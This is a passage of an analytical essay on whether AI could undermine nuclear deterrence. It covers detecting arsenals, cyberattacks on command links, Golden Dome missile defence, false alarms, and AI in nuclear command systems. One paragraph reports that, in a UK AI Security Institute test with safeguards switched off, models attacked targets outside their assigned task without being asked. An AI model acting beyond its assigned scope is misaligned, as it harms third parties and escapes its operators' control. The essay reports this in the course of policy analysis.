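Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably hold, though they expect the effort to preserve it to cause an expensive and dangerous arms race. They agree with Pimpale that AI would improve detection and that a sudden advance could leave a state temporarily exposed, but they disagree with Pimpale about how much risk an attacker could accept. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed them, reports their view that even a 95 per cent effective first strike would not change the stakes. If 5 per cent of China's arsenal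 survived, it would still have 31 warheads. Pimpale relies on missile defence to stop the surviving warheads, but Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt it could.

They also put much more weight on the fact that nobody can test a disarming strike on a real enemy beforehand. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to have located every Chinese weapon. This is a strong objection, but it applies more to destroying weapons than to finding them. A navy can follow submarines for years and check its guesses when they return to port, as the Americans did in the Cold War, but it cannot practise sinking all of them within minutes while also hitting every silo and truck. Pimpale himself calls coordination by far the biggest uncertainty in suppressing a quick response.

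The remaining disagreement is about who adapts faster. Pimpale expects the state with better AI to overcome each countermeasure before its rival can devise another. Winter-Levy replies that many countermeasures need no advanced technology, so the rival does not have to keep up in AI. He seems right about trucks, where nets and decoys are cheap. Submarines are a harder case because a navy can reroute them quickly but would need much longer to replace them.

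### Months of lead, years of building

Pimpale estimates that the United States currently leads China in AI by about seven months, and thinks this lead could easily reverse. He estimates that a state with a sufficient lead would need two to four years to build a system for tracking submarines, and two to five years to be able to disarm its rival. At first sight, a seven-month lead looks far too short for either.

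The comparison also depends on how long the countermeasure takes. Suppose the leader needs A years to build its new sensors, and the rival needs C years to counter them once it has equally good AI. If the lead is L years, the rival is exposed when

L + C > A.

For mobile missiles, L is about 0.6 years and C might be half a year. If the leader's radar satellites take two years, the rival can have its nets and decoys ready almost a year before the satellites work. It could start even sooner, since it doesn't need advanced AI to put up a net.

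The result for submarines is less comforting. Pimpale estimates that a new class would take five to seven years even with extremely advanced AI doing most of the design work. If the rival needed new submarines, it would be exposed for at least a year and a half. Most of that exposure would remain even if both sides had equal AI, because sensors that take four years to build would arrive a year before submarines that take five. Both sides could then be exposed at once. New patrol routes, decoys and jamming might close the gap sooner, so the estimate is more useful for showing the risk of slow shipbuilding than for predicting how long the exposure would last.

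Faster AI-led research would make a short lead more valuable. If AI sped up research tenfold, seven months of research would equal nearly six years at the old pace. The leader might also use its AI to improve its AI, which would lengthen the lead. But the satellites would not arrive ten times as soon. If a four-year programme is half research and half building and testing, making the research ten times as fast cuts the total only to 2.2 years. Armed forces would still have to test the equipment, change their plans and train people to use it.

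Software could avoid much of this delay. If a state already has the satellites and microphones, a better way to interpret their data might work within weeks, and Winter-Levy points out that the rival might not know about it. Thousands of new sensors in the ocean would be much easier to notice. The Modern War Institute expects decisive leads in this contest to be brief and hard to judge at the time. Even a brief lead would be dangerous if only the state that had it knew about it.

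### Whose deterrent would fail first

Lieber and Press expect the most powerful states to keep forces that can survive, while weaker states with smaller arsenals struggle to do so. Long and Green likewise note that counterforce might work against a small arsenal even if it could not have limited Soviet retaliation in the late Cold War. North Korea looks the most exposed, with about 60 warheads, a small territory and the United States as its main adversary. Pakistan has more warheads, but how exposed it is depends on whether India could obtain the necessary AI and sensors. China has missiles in silos, on trucks and on submarines, so an attacker would need several methods to work at once.

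Britain could be more vulnerable because its whole nuclear force depends on submarines, and most navies keep only some of their submarines at sea. However, Pimpale expects Russia, Britain's most obvious nuclear adversary, to lag well behind in AI.

Waltz's ten hidden weapons would be surprisingly hard to eliminate. To be 99.9 per cent sure of destroying all ten, an attacker needs a probability of destroying each one, k, of about 0.9999. For a hundred weapons, k must be about 0.99999. Neither level is realistic if each weapon is hidden in its own way.

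A small arsenal is in more danger when its weapons share a pattern that an AI system could learn. A few weapons of another kind, hidden by people with different habits, might add more protection than ten more of the same. Waltz's case for small arsenals can still hold despite better detection if arsenals are varied in this way, but a varied force costs more and is harder to run than the one he thought weak states could easily build. States that doubt their second-strike forces may also turn to automation. Horowitz (2026) expects them to be more likely than states with more confidence in their forces to use AI in ways that could make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

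## Whether retaliation could be blocked after a first strike

An attacker who has missed some of the victim's weapons could still escape retaliation if nobody with the authority to order it survives, if the order never reaches the crews, if the missiles fail, or if the attacker's defences stop the warheads.

Waltz's second condition is that no attacker can count on blocking retaliation after a first strike. In 1981 he wrote that the speed of technological change did not matter very much to the nuclear balance "short of an antiballistic missile (ABM) breakthrough". That exception covers intercepting missiles but not attacking the command system.

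### Getting the order to the crews

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan separates the decision to use nuclear weapons from "force direction", or carrying that decision out. An attacker could target either. It might kill the leaders authorized to give the order, which strategists call *decapitation*. It might also destroy the satellites and radars those leaders would use to learn what has happened, or cut the leaders' links to the weapons.

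An attacker would have many targets. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch, ground radars, fixed and mobile command centres, and communications on the ground and in space. Some states' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. AI would not help much against these bunkers, because the difficulty is destroying them rather than finding them. It could be more useful for tracking mobile command posts.

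A state's order to retaliate is harder to block if the state can send it by several routes. Suppose there are five routes and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of cutting each one. If the routes fail independently, the attacker has only a 77 per cent chance of cutting all five. To raise that to 99.9 per cent, the attacker would need a chance of about 99.98 per cent on each route. But routes that rely on the same faulty software may fail together. Winter-Levy says states therefore use different frequencies and different software, and some of the equipment may not be digital.

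Keeping a network disconnected from the internet also helps by removing the easiest way in. But even an isolated network needs repairs, new software and people to run it, and an attacker could exploit any of these.

Leaders can also order retaliation in advance. British missile submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The letter may tell him to retaliate, so an attacker could kill the whole British government, cut every link to the submarine, and still risk retaliation. The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, a system meant to trigger retaliation automatically if the leadership was lost, though such a system creates its own dangers.

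Winter-Levy suggests that a cyberattack on command might mainly delay retaliation while the attacker carries out the rest of a first strike. Delay does the most harm to states that already rely on launching early. A state that plans to launch its silo missiles on warning has less than half an hour, so it could lose most of them if the order is delayed by twenty minutes. A submarine on patrol can fire even if the order takes three days to arrive, unless the attacker finds it in the meantime.

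### What AI cyber tests show

Winter-Levy considers cyber operations the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, and also the hardest to assess. Evidence from 2026 indicates that AI systems are improving quickly at them. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability, the level above High in the company's own safety framework.

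Later that month the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, the model completed a simulated supply-chain attack, which reaches a victim through trusted software or suppliers, in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3 per cent. In these runs, the models attacked targets outside their assigned task without being asked to.

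A fourfold improvement between two models is striking, but a nuclear command network would be a very different target from the Institute's simulation. The Institute could run its simulation many times, whereas an attacker opening a nuclear war gets one attempt. Even a 95 per cent success rate would be much too low for an attacker who needs to be 99.9 per cent sure. Unlike a simulation, whose builders know everything in it, a military command network is secret, and parts of it may be beyond the reach of any software.

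The attacker cannot rehearse on the real network either, because the victim might mistake the intrusion for the start of a first strike. Winter-Levy points out that the attacker would have to practise on a copy, which would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the original. The attacker would also need to keep its access until the day of the attack, and could be discovered in the meantime. A defender might unknowingly remove that access by replacing old equipment.

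These obstacles should make an attacker doubtful, but they reassure the defender less. A state can check that its links work, but it can't easily prove that no intruder could stop them later. The Soviet navy, for example, kept trusting its cable in the Sea of Okhotsk long after the Americans had tapped it. The best remedy may be for a state to search its own network with AI before a rival does. Lalwani recommends that governments review their nuclear systems for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit. A state has an advantage in searching its own systems because it has the designs and can test the equipment, but if it is far behind in AI, it might still miss faults that its rival could find.

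### Three chances to intercept a missile

A defender can try to destroy an intercontinental missile while its engines are burning, while its warhead is coasting through space, or as the warhead comes down. The whole flight takes half an hour, and Lalwani notes that the missile moves at around 20 times the speed of sound.

The *boost phase* lasts for the first three to five minutes. The missile's burning engines make it easy to see, and it has not yet released its warheads or decoys, so one hit destroys everything on board. But an interceptor has to reach it in time. Russia and China can launch from deep inside their own territory, so the interceptors would probably have to be in space. Interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth constantly, so most are too far away at any given moment.

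This geometry makes boost-phase defence very expensive. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), in its May 2026 cost estimate for a national missile defence, assumed 7,800 interceptor satellites to engage ten missiles launched at nearly the same time, or 780 per missile. Drag from the thin upper atmosphere would also pull the satellites down within about five years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so the owner would have to keep replacing them.

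The *midcourse phase*, when the warhead coasts through space, takes up most of the flight. The existing American defence works in this phase, with 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* says that an attack of even moderate scale would overwhelm them. The defender has more time than in the boost phase, but has to tell warheads from decoys. With no air to slow it down, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead.

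If each interceptor has an even chance of hitting its target and misses are independent, four interceptors have about a 94 per cent chance of destroying one object. At four per object, 44 interceptors can target 11 objects. A single missile carrying one warhead and ten convincing decoys would use them all up, and the warhead would still have about a 6 per cent chance of getting through.

In the *terminal phase* the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, where the air slows the balloons and they fall behind. The defender has very little time left by then, and an interceptor can protect only the area around it, so the defender would need batteries near every city it wanted to save. Winter-Levy draws a similar contrast with Israel's Iron Dome, which protects small areas from small rockets.

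Adding missiles and decoys is usually cheaper than adding interceptors. CBO estimated that a missile defence system would cost just over $1 trillion to acquire. About 70 per cent of that was for space-based interceptors designed to counter ten missiles launched together, or over $70 billion per missile. Countering twenty missiles launched together from the same region would take roughly twice as many satellites. Missiles launched an hour apart would be easier to handle, because other satellites would have moved into place.

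### Golden Dome

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a defence, now called Golden Dome, against attacks by "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", which would include Russia and China. A system that could stop a Russian or Chinese attack would be the breakthrough that Waltz ruled out.

The first stage is much more modest. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that it would focus on defending against rogue-state attacks and decapitation attempts. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that this stage should be complete by 2028 and will mostly connect existing equipment. A second stage, due by 2035, would use newer technology, such as directed-energy weapons.

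Nobody has yet shown that the space-based interceptors will work. Twelve companies are competing to develop them for up to $3.2 billion. Guetlein announced in August that all twelve had passed the first ground tests, but Bloomberg reported on 30 November that officials had dropped five of them from parts of the competition for performing poorly at that stage (CNA, *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*). Flight tests are due to begin in 2027. ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* dates the first attempt to destroy a missile in flight to 2029 and the purchase of the winning design to 2030 at the earliest.

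Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion, while CBO estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein says CBO is not estimating what he is building, but the Pentagon has refused to brief CBO on its plans, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap comes from his design being smaller. He has told lawmakers that the interceptors will not go into production if they prove unaffordable, according to MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years*.

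Funding is uncertain too. For 2027 the Pentagon requested only $398 million for Golden Dome through the ordinary budget and $17.1 billion through a one-off bill. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that Senate appropriators wrote that relying on one-off money threatened the programme's success.

Even CBO's more expensive system could not "fully counter a large attack" by Russia or China, according to a passage quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. This doesn't settle whether Waltz's condition would hold, because his condition concerns retaliation after a first strike, which may be much smaller. Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* puts China's arsenal at 460 intercontinental missiles. If an American strike destroyed 99 per cent of them,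 about five would be left, and a system able to engage ten at once might stop them. The surviving missiles might also arrive at different times, because their crews would be out of touch with one another.

A Chinese planner therefore has reason to worry even about a defence that could never stop a full Chinese attack. CBO says the strategic effects are unclear because they depend on how capable an adversary thinks the system is. If China overestimates the system, it may build more missiles than it needs.

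For the United States, the system could support Waltz's condition. Trump's order also aims to guarantee the country's "secure second-strike capability", and a defence against decapitation strikes would help American leaders live long enough to order retaliation.

### What AI could change about interception

Winter-Levy expects AI to help predict a missile's path, speed up decisions after a launch, and tell warheads from decoys. It might also help engineers design lighter and more agile interceptors.

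An AI system that distinguishes warheads from decoys would be valuable only if it almost never mistook a warhead for a decoy. If it recognized every decoy but also dismissed one real warhead in fifty, at least 2 per cent of warheads would get through, however many interceptors the defender had. The defender would also have to train the system on examples of its rival's decoys. Winter-Levy points out that the rival has strong reasons to hide these, or to stage misleading missile tests to spoil the data.

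Better engineering could make boost-phase defence cheaper. If an interceptor could reach twice as far before the missile's engines stopped, it would cover about four times the area, and the number of satellites needed might fall from 7,800 to around 2,000. The rival could cancel this gain by halving its missiles' burn time, though it would have to redesign and replace them.

Pimpale's argument about cheap hardware applies more strongly here than to radar satellites. If AI cut costs tenfold, the price of engaging each missile would fall from over $70 billion to about $7 billion. That would still be too expensive against a rival that can keep adding missiles, but it might be worth paying for a state that planned to strike first and needed to stop only the few missiles that survived.

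Interceptors would not stop every kind of retaliation. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a supposed range of thousands of miles, and a state could also smuggle a bomb into its enemy's territory, much as Waltz imagined. Smuggling would be hard to organize after a nuclear attack, so the bomb would have to be in place beforehand. If the enemy found it hidden in a port, the discovery might start a war.

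Thousands of interceptors in orbit would be easy to notice, as would new sensors in the ocean, and China could respond to the interceptors by building missiles and decoys. But it would have to protect its command links without knowing whether anyone had found a way into them.

### From a hundred warheads to none

The links matter together, because a warhead has to get past all of them. Suppose the victim has 100 warheads, the first strike destroys each with a probability of 99 per cent, and the defences intercept 90 per cent of the rest. Each warhead then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching its target. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one arrives is

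1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.1)^100

or about 9.5 per cent. That is still about 95 times the illustrative deterrence threshold of 0.1 per cent. Unreliable missiles would not help him much. If one in ten failed in flight, the figure would fall only to 8.6 per cent.

An attack on command changes the result more. The table assumes that the attacker blocks the order for either every surviving weapon or none.

| Warheads destroyed | Survivors intercepted | Chance of blocking the order | Chance at least one arrives |
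|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| 99% | 90% | 0% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 99% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 90% | 90% | 0.95% |
| 99% | 90% | 99% | 0.095% |

The last row falls just below the threshold, so three attacks that are each inadequate alone could be enough in combination. Even if AI cannot defeat any single link, that does not show that deterrence is safe. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right that each of these tasks is extremely hard, but the attacker does not need to do all of them perfectly.

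He still has to trust the numbers, even though he could not test the three attacks together beforehand. If he thinks there is even a 1 per cent chance that the victim will notice the preparations and fire first, the risk in the last row goes back up to about 1.1 per cent. Most of the danger would then come from a failure that the calculation left out.

The result also depends on how much damage the attacker's leaders would accept, and a willingness to lose one more city can matter more than a large improvement in the interceptors. A leader who could bear to lose one city would care about the chance of two or more warheads arriving. If 99 per cent of the warheads are destroyed and 90 per cent of the rest are intercepted, that chance is about 0.46 per cent, still above the threshold. A leader who could bear to lose two cities would care about the chance of three or more arriving, which is about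 0.015 per cent, well below the threshold.

But warheads often survive or are destroyed in groups. Suppose the same 100 warheads were split evenly among five submarines, and the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of sinking each submarine. The chance that any warhead arrives would fall from 9.5 to 4.3 per cent, because usually all five submarines would sink. The chance that two or more arrive would rise from 0.46 to about 3 per cent, because one surviving submarine could fire all 20 of its warheads. Being willing to lose one city would therefore reduce this attacker's risk only from 4.3 to about 3 per cent.

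Shared failures can also work against the victim. If all its weapons depend on a single order, an attacker who is 99.9 per cent sure of blocking that order has reached the threshold without destroying or intercepting anything, and extra warheads would not protect the victim. This is the only way a cyberattack alone could defeat a large, varied and well-hidden arsenal, and a state can guard against it without matching its rival's AI. Even if an attacker has cut every communication link, it still faces about ten times the risk it could accept if it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a submarine commander will open a letter telling him to fire.

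## False alarms, accidents and AI in command systems

The letter in a British submarine's safe makes retaliation very hard to block. But the commander must judge correctly whether a nuclear strike has destroyed his country, and if he wrongly concludes that one has, he may start the war that the letter is meant to prevent. Other ways of ensuring that weapons will fire after an attack also carry some risk that somebody will fire them when there has been no attack.

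Two of Waltz's requirements deal with this risk. A force should not have to fire early to survive, because the warning may be false, and its weapons should not be prone to accidental or unauthorized use. Waltz expected new nuclear states to take good care of their weapons because "they have every incentive to do so". An accidental strike on another country could bring retaliation. He added that the United States, the Soviet Union and China had kept control of their forces even when those forces were new, crude and presumably hard to control, and when their quarrels were most bitter.

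Waltz also thought that any state able to build a bomb would have experts able to look after it. Political turmoil did not worry him much either, and he asked whom factions fighting for power in a nuclear state would aim the weapons at. He thought a nuclear explosion in a civil war would be a national tragedy, but he did not expect it to start an international war.

States have a real incentive to prevent accidental nuclear war, but that does not guarantee they will succeed. Pilots also have every reason not to crash, yet flying became safe only after engineers had studied a great many crashes, and nobody can learn to prevent accidental nuclear war that way.

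### Why careful organizations have accidents

Sagan bases his reply on *Normal Accidents*, Charles Perrow's study of hazardous technologies such as nuclear power plants, chemical plants and oil tankers. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable over time in any system with two properties. *Interactive complexity* means the parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot readily understand. *Tight coupling* means one step follows another quickly and in a fixed order, leaving little time to stop and think.

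Complexity and tight coupling are each manageable alone. A university is complex, but staff usually have time to fix a timetable error. When a tightly coupled assembly line stops, an engineer can usually see why. If a system has both properties, small failures can combine faster than anyone can work out what is happening. A large nuclear command system has both, because it links many sensors, weapons and headquarters and must be able to retaliate promptly.

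Some organization theorists are more optimistic. They think an organization can be extremely reliable if it installs backup devices, learns from its mistakes and trains its members in a culture of safety. Sagan expects problems with all three. Leaders tend to blame operators for an accident, since firing someone is cheaper than changing a procedure. Operators who know this have good reason not to report incidents. A strong shared culture can make members despise outside critics and cover up failures. Backup devices make a system more complicated and may hide faults. Organizations sometimes add them anyway, to look active or to get a unit a bigger budget.

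A backup device nearly caused this kind of trouble at Thule, an American base in Greenland. The United States built radars there to detect Soviet missiles and planned to launch its bombers on warning. But if the link to Thule went dead, nobody would know whether the equipment had failed or an attack had begun, so the air defence command installed sensors that would report a nuclear explosion. Strategic Air Command (SAC) wanted its own source of warning, so it also kept a B-52 bomber circling overhead.

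The bomber belonged to SAC's airborne alert force, so it carried hydrogen bombs. Sagan found that nobody at the Pentagon or SAC headquarters had considered what would happen if it crashed and one of the bombs exploded. The radar would have gone silent, the sensors would have detected a nuclear explosion, and the bomber's crew would have stopped answering. All three would have seemed to confirm a Soviet attack.

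In January 1968 a B-52 on this mission crashed near the base. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion. Civilian officials ended the airborne alert that year. According to Sagan, SAC still planned to fly nuclear-armed bombers over Thule in future crises.

### Near misses in October 1962

Sagan's best-known cases come from the Cuban missile crisis. As the crisis began, SAC secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. It then launched the tenth over the Pacific in a previously scheduled test. Nobody in charge had considered how Soviet intelligence might interpret a launch from a base that had just gone on nuclear alert.

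During the Cuban missile crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them immediately on their own, which seriously violated the safety rules. When the incident was investigated after the crisis, someone altered the evidence to keep the investigators' superiors from finding out.

On 28 October the North American Air Defense Command received a report that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida, but no explosion followed. A radar operator had inserted a test tape that simulated an attack from Cuba, and officers in the control room mistook it for a real one. In a fuller account, *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan explains that a satellite had come into view at about the same time, so the radar was tracking a real object.

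The same book also describes a false alarm on 25 October, when a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and shot at it. A faulty alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin then signalled that war might have begun, and pilots ran to their aircraft before an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

These incidents varied in how dangerous they were. The Malmstrom officers gained the ability to fire but did not use it. The Vandenberg test could have caused a war only if Soviet observers had noticed it and misread it. The Tampa warning was more direct, but it concerned a single missile. Even if the missile had been real, the United States would still have had nearly all its weapons, so its officers could wait to see whether there was an explosion in Tampa.

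An optimist can therefore say that other safeguards worked. Sagan replies that the organizations learned very little, and that US commands repeated these risky operations during the alert of October 1973. The absence of an accidental war is some evidence about how dangerous such incidents are. If there had been twenty comparable incidents, each with a 10 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been only about 12 per cent, so the true risk was probably lower. With a 1 per cent chance each, the chance of avoiding war would have been about 82 per cent. The record therefore counts against the most alarming reading of Sagan's cases, but it is consistent with a risk that no government would knowingly accept.

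A critic could also agree with Sagan about accidents and still doubt his remedies. Sagan wants the United States to keep working against the spread of nuclear weapons. But pressure on a state that is building its first bomb can cause a crisis, and accidents are most dangerous in a crisis, when each government is ready to believe the worst.

### New nuclear states

Waltz asked why new nuclear states should have more difficulty than the old ones. Sagan answered that many will be poorer, more secretive and closer to their enemies. United Nations inspectors who examined Iraq's bomb design after the 1991 Gulf War thought a rifle bullet might set it off. A state that hides its programme also can't carry out full-scale tests, which makes safer designs harder to develop. In the early Cold War, the superpowers had many hours to check a warning because bombers were slow, but India and Pakistan share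 a border and have had very little time from the beginning.

Political turmoil can be dangerous even if no faction wants to use a bomb. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, Marshal Nie Rongzhen ordered a missile test that sent a live nuclear warhead 800 kilometres across China. According to Sagan, Nie knew the risks but believed the weapons programme needed a dramatic success to protect it from the radicals.

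Waltz still has a good answer for the smallest arsenals. A state with ten warheads can store them apart from its missiles, so a false alarm or a disobedient officer can do little harm. Sagan recommends that the United States and Russia become more like new nuclear states in this respect. However, a state can do this only while it is confident that its warheads would survive in storage.

### Petrov's false alarm

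On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system reported the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that it was a false alarm, partly because a first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles. The satellites had in fact picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

If Petrov had reported an attack, Soviet leaders would still have had to order a launch. But relations with the United States were unusually bad that month, and the leaders would have had only minutes to question the report. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, suggests that people who want a "human in the loop" of nuclear decisions have someone like Petrov in mind. Petrov was useful because he knew things about war that the warning system did not take into account and was willing to act on them.

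### Why states prepare to fire early

A state that fears it will lose its weapons or its leaders can make retaliation more certain by launching on warning, letting lower-ranking officers decide, or building a system that retaliates automatically. All of these options raise the risk of a mistake.

Launching on warning leaves very little time. Sagan notes that once missile submarines were patrolling off the coasts in the 1970s, the superpowers had to plan for having less than ten minutes. Before the warheads land, officers must detect the launch, check it and reach the leader, who must decide and send an order, and the order must take effect.

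Delegating launch authority can give local commanders more time, but they may have less information. During the Gulf War, Saddam Hussein gave senior officers of a security unit advance authority over 25 missiles with biological warheads and 50 with chemical warheads. They were to fire at Israel if they believed that a nuclear weapon had hit Baghdad. They might have concluded this from something they saw, or simply from losing all contact with the capital. On 28 January 1991, an American air strike on an ammunition bunker near Basra caused an explosion so large that the Soviet Union and Israel asked Washington whether it had used a nuclear weapon. Iraqi officers with no link to Baghdad and no satellites would have had even more trouble telling whether such an explosion was nuclear.

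The Soviet Union's Perimeter system went further, though it was less automatic than its nickname, Dead Hand, suggests. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers, especially Valery Yarynich, who worked on it. It entered service in the mid-1980s, and leaders could activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the high command, the authority to fire would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could launch rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast the launch order to missiles across the country. Soviet designers considered a version with no crew but, by these accounts, never deployed it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still in service, but outsiders do not know how it works now.

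Perimeter could have made a launch on a false alarm less likely. A leader who trusted it did not have to fire on an uncertain warning, because retaliation was possible even if he waited and was killed. But the final decision would have fallen to a few officers underground who could hardly check what had happened. The Soviet Union also kept the system secret, which limited its value as a deterrent because it could deter only attackers who knew about it.

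Waltz's reasoning implies that states try too hard to make retaliation certain. A command system that failed nine times out of ten after an attack would still leave a 10 per cent chance of retaliation, a hundred times the illustrative deterrence threshold of 0.1 per cent. A government could therefore give up much of its system's reliability to make an accidental launch less likely. Governments may refuse because they also want to destroy enemy weapons before they are launched, or because few leaders would stake their country on this calculation.

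### Where AI could enter the command system

The danger of using AI in a command system could vary greatly with what it is used for. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarizes a meeting of more than 60 specialists who discussed eight possible uses. They thought that AI used in research and development might carry less risk, while AI that advised leaders on nuclear decisions could carry extreme risk. The table covers the uses closest to a decision to fire.

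| Use | What AI could improve | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and warning | Quicker and more consistent detection of launches | It misreads a harmless event unlike any in its training data |
| Assessment | Combining reports from many sensors and agencies | One error turns up in several reports and looks like confirmation |
| Planning and advice | Faster checks of war plans and more options for leaders | It leaves out waiting or negotiation, or sounds surer than it should |
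| Message handling | Sending orders around damaged links | It delays or changes an order, or passes on a forged one |
| Launch | Retaliation even if every leader is dead | Nobody has a chance to notice a mistake |

Early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches (Agahi 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). In September 2025 Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command systems. Five months later the participants in the Federation's meeting assumed that AI was already in some parts of the American system. Shanahan and the participants may differ partly because they count different things as AI and as part of the command system. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 systems for nuclear command and communications, and many others feed information into them.

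### Warnings of an attack that has never happened

Engineers can train an AI system to recognize missile launches because states test missiles often. But they have no recording of a real nuclear attack, so they have to simulate one. A system trained on simulations might mistake an exercise for a war, as the officers did with the Tampa tape. It would also have no examples of the next strange but harmless event, just as nobody had prepared the Soviet satellites for that reflection off the clouds.

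Because attacks are so rare, most alarms are false even if the sensors are good. Suppose that a real attack happens once in a thousand years on average, that the system always detects it, and that a serious false alarm happens once in ten years. Only about 1 per cent of alarms are then real. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, about 9 per cent are real, so a leader who fired on an alarm would still be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

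In a crisis, the leader's fears can dominate this calculation. Suppose he thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy will attack this week. The original system has about a 0.2 per cent chance of a false alarm in any one week, so he would conclude that an alarm was about 98 per cent likely to be real. Better sensors will not correct a badly wrong estimate of the enemy's intentions. The crisis might also make false alarms more frequent, because both sides are moving forces and running their equipment harder.

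People may also trust the system too much. Shanahan warns of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what a machine reports, particularly under stress and with little time. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, adds that AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong. Suppose that a false alarm now occurs every ten years and leaders act on one in a thousand. That would produce a mistaken launch once in 10,000 years on average. If AI cuts false alarms to one a century, but leaders trust the new system enough to act on one in fifty, the interval falls to 5,000 years, so a mistaken launch becomes twice as likely despite a tenfold drop in false alarms.

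### Shared errors

Officers can guard against a bad warning by asking for confirmation from a different kind of sensor, such as radar after a satellite report. This works well if the sensors fail independently. If satellites and radars each give a false alarm during one hour in 10,000, both would do so at the same time in one hour in 100 million, or about once in 11,400 years. But if they use the same AI software, and 1 per cent of the satellites' false alarms therefore also appear on radar, a false confirmation would occur about once in 114 years, 100 times as often.

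AI can also give separate reports a common source without anyone in the command system knowing. An analyst elsewhere in government might use a language model to summarize intelligence, and a military assessment might then draw on that summary. If another office has used the same model, the president could receive two reports that agree because they contain the same mistake. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He also warns that an adversary could use faked audio or video of leaders to distort what the other side believes during a crisis.

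### Who gets the time that AI saves

If an AI system checks a warning three minutes faster, the leader might have three more minutes to think. This is one of the best arguments for using it, especially when a submarine-launched missile could be less than ten minutes away. But military planners could instead use that time to schedule an earlier launch, and an enemy that expected a faster response might act faster too.

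A participant in the Federation of American Scientists' meeting argued that slowness can be useful in itself, because messages that pass through diplomats and other people give both sides time to calm down. These delays may disappear if governments treat speed as an advantage. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days, and Kennedy did not have to answer each Soviet move within minutes. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 treats adopting AI as a race, which makes armed forces less likely to forgo time savings.

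Pressure to hurry could also come from a rival's AI. A state that fears its rival can use AI to find its submarines has more reason to launch on warning, even if the fear is mistaken and its own command system uses no AI.

### Sagan's organizations with AI in them

AI could remove some of the faults that Sagan describes. It could do night-shift work without the lapses that boredom causes in people. Software that labelled every simulated track as a test could have prevented the Tampa alarm, and secure automatic records would have made it harder to hide what the officers did at Malmstrom. The Federation of American Scientists counts maintenance and searching for software flaws among the less risky uses of AI.

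More importantly, superhuman AI might foresee accidents that people miss. Perrow's argument depends on people being unable to foresee every way in which the parts of a complicated system may interact. An AI system that could examine millions of combinations might have read the plans for the radars, sensors and bombers together and pointed out that a bomber crash at Thule could look like an attack. This is probably the best reason to hope that AI would strengthen Waltz's condition.

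However, somebody would have to give the AI all the plans, which secrecy makes difficult, and somebody would have to act on what it found. SAC already had evidence of the danger at Thule in 1968 and still wanted to fly the mission in a crisis. The officers who opposed RAND's advice in the 1950s did not lack information either. AI can help an organization that is looking for problems, but it is much less useful to one that does not want to know about them.

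AI may also reproduce these faults in a new form. Engineers might train a warning system to score well on simulated attacks, and a command might then treat the score as proof of safety, which would be another case of goal displacement. An officer can blame the machine if he accepts a false warning, but he will have to explain himself if he wrongly rejects a real one. The necessary experts also do not work together. The Federation's participants complained that policymakers often do not understand the models and that AI developers often do not understand nuclear operations.

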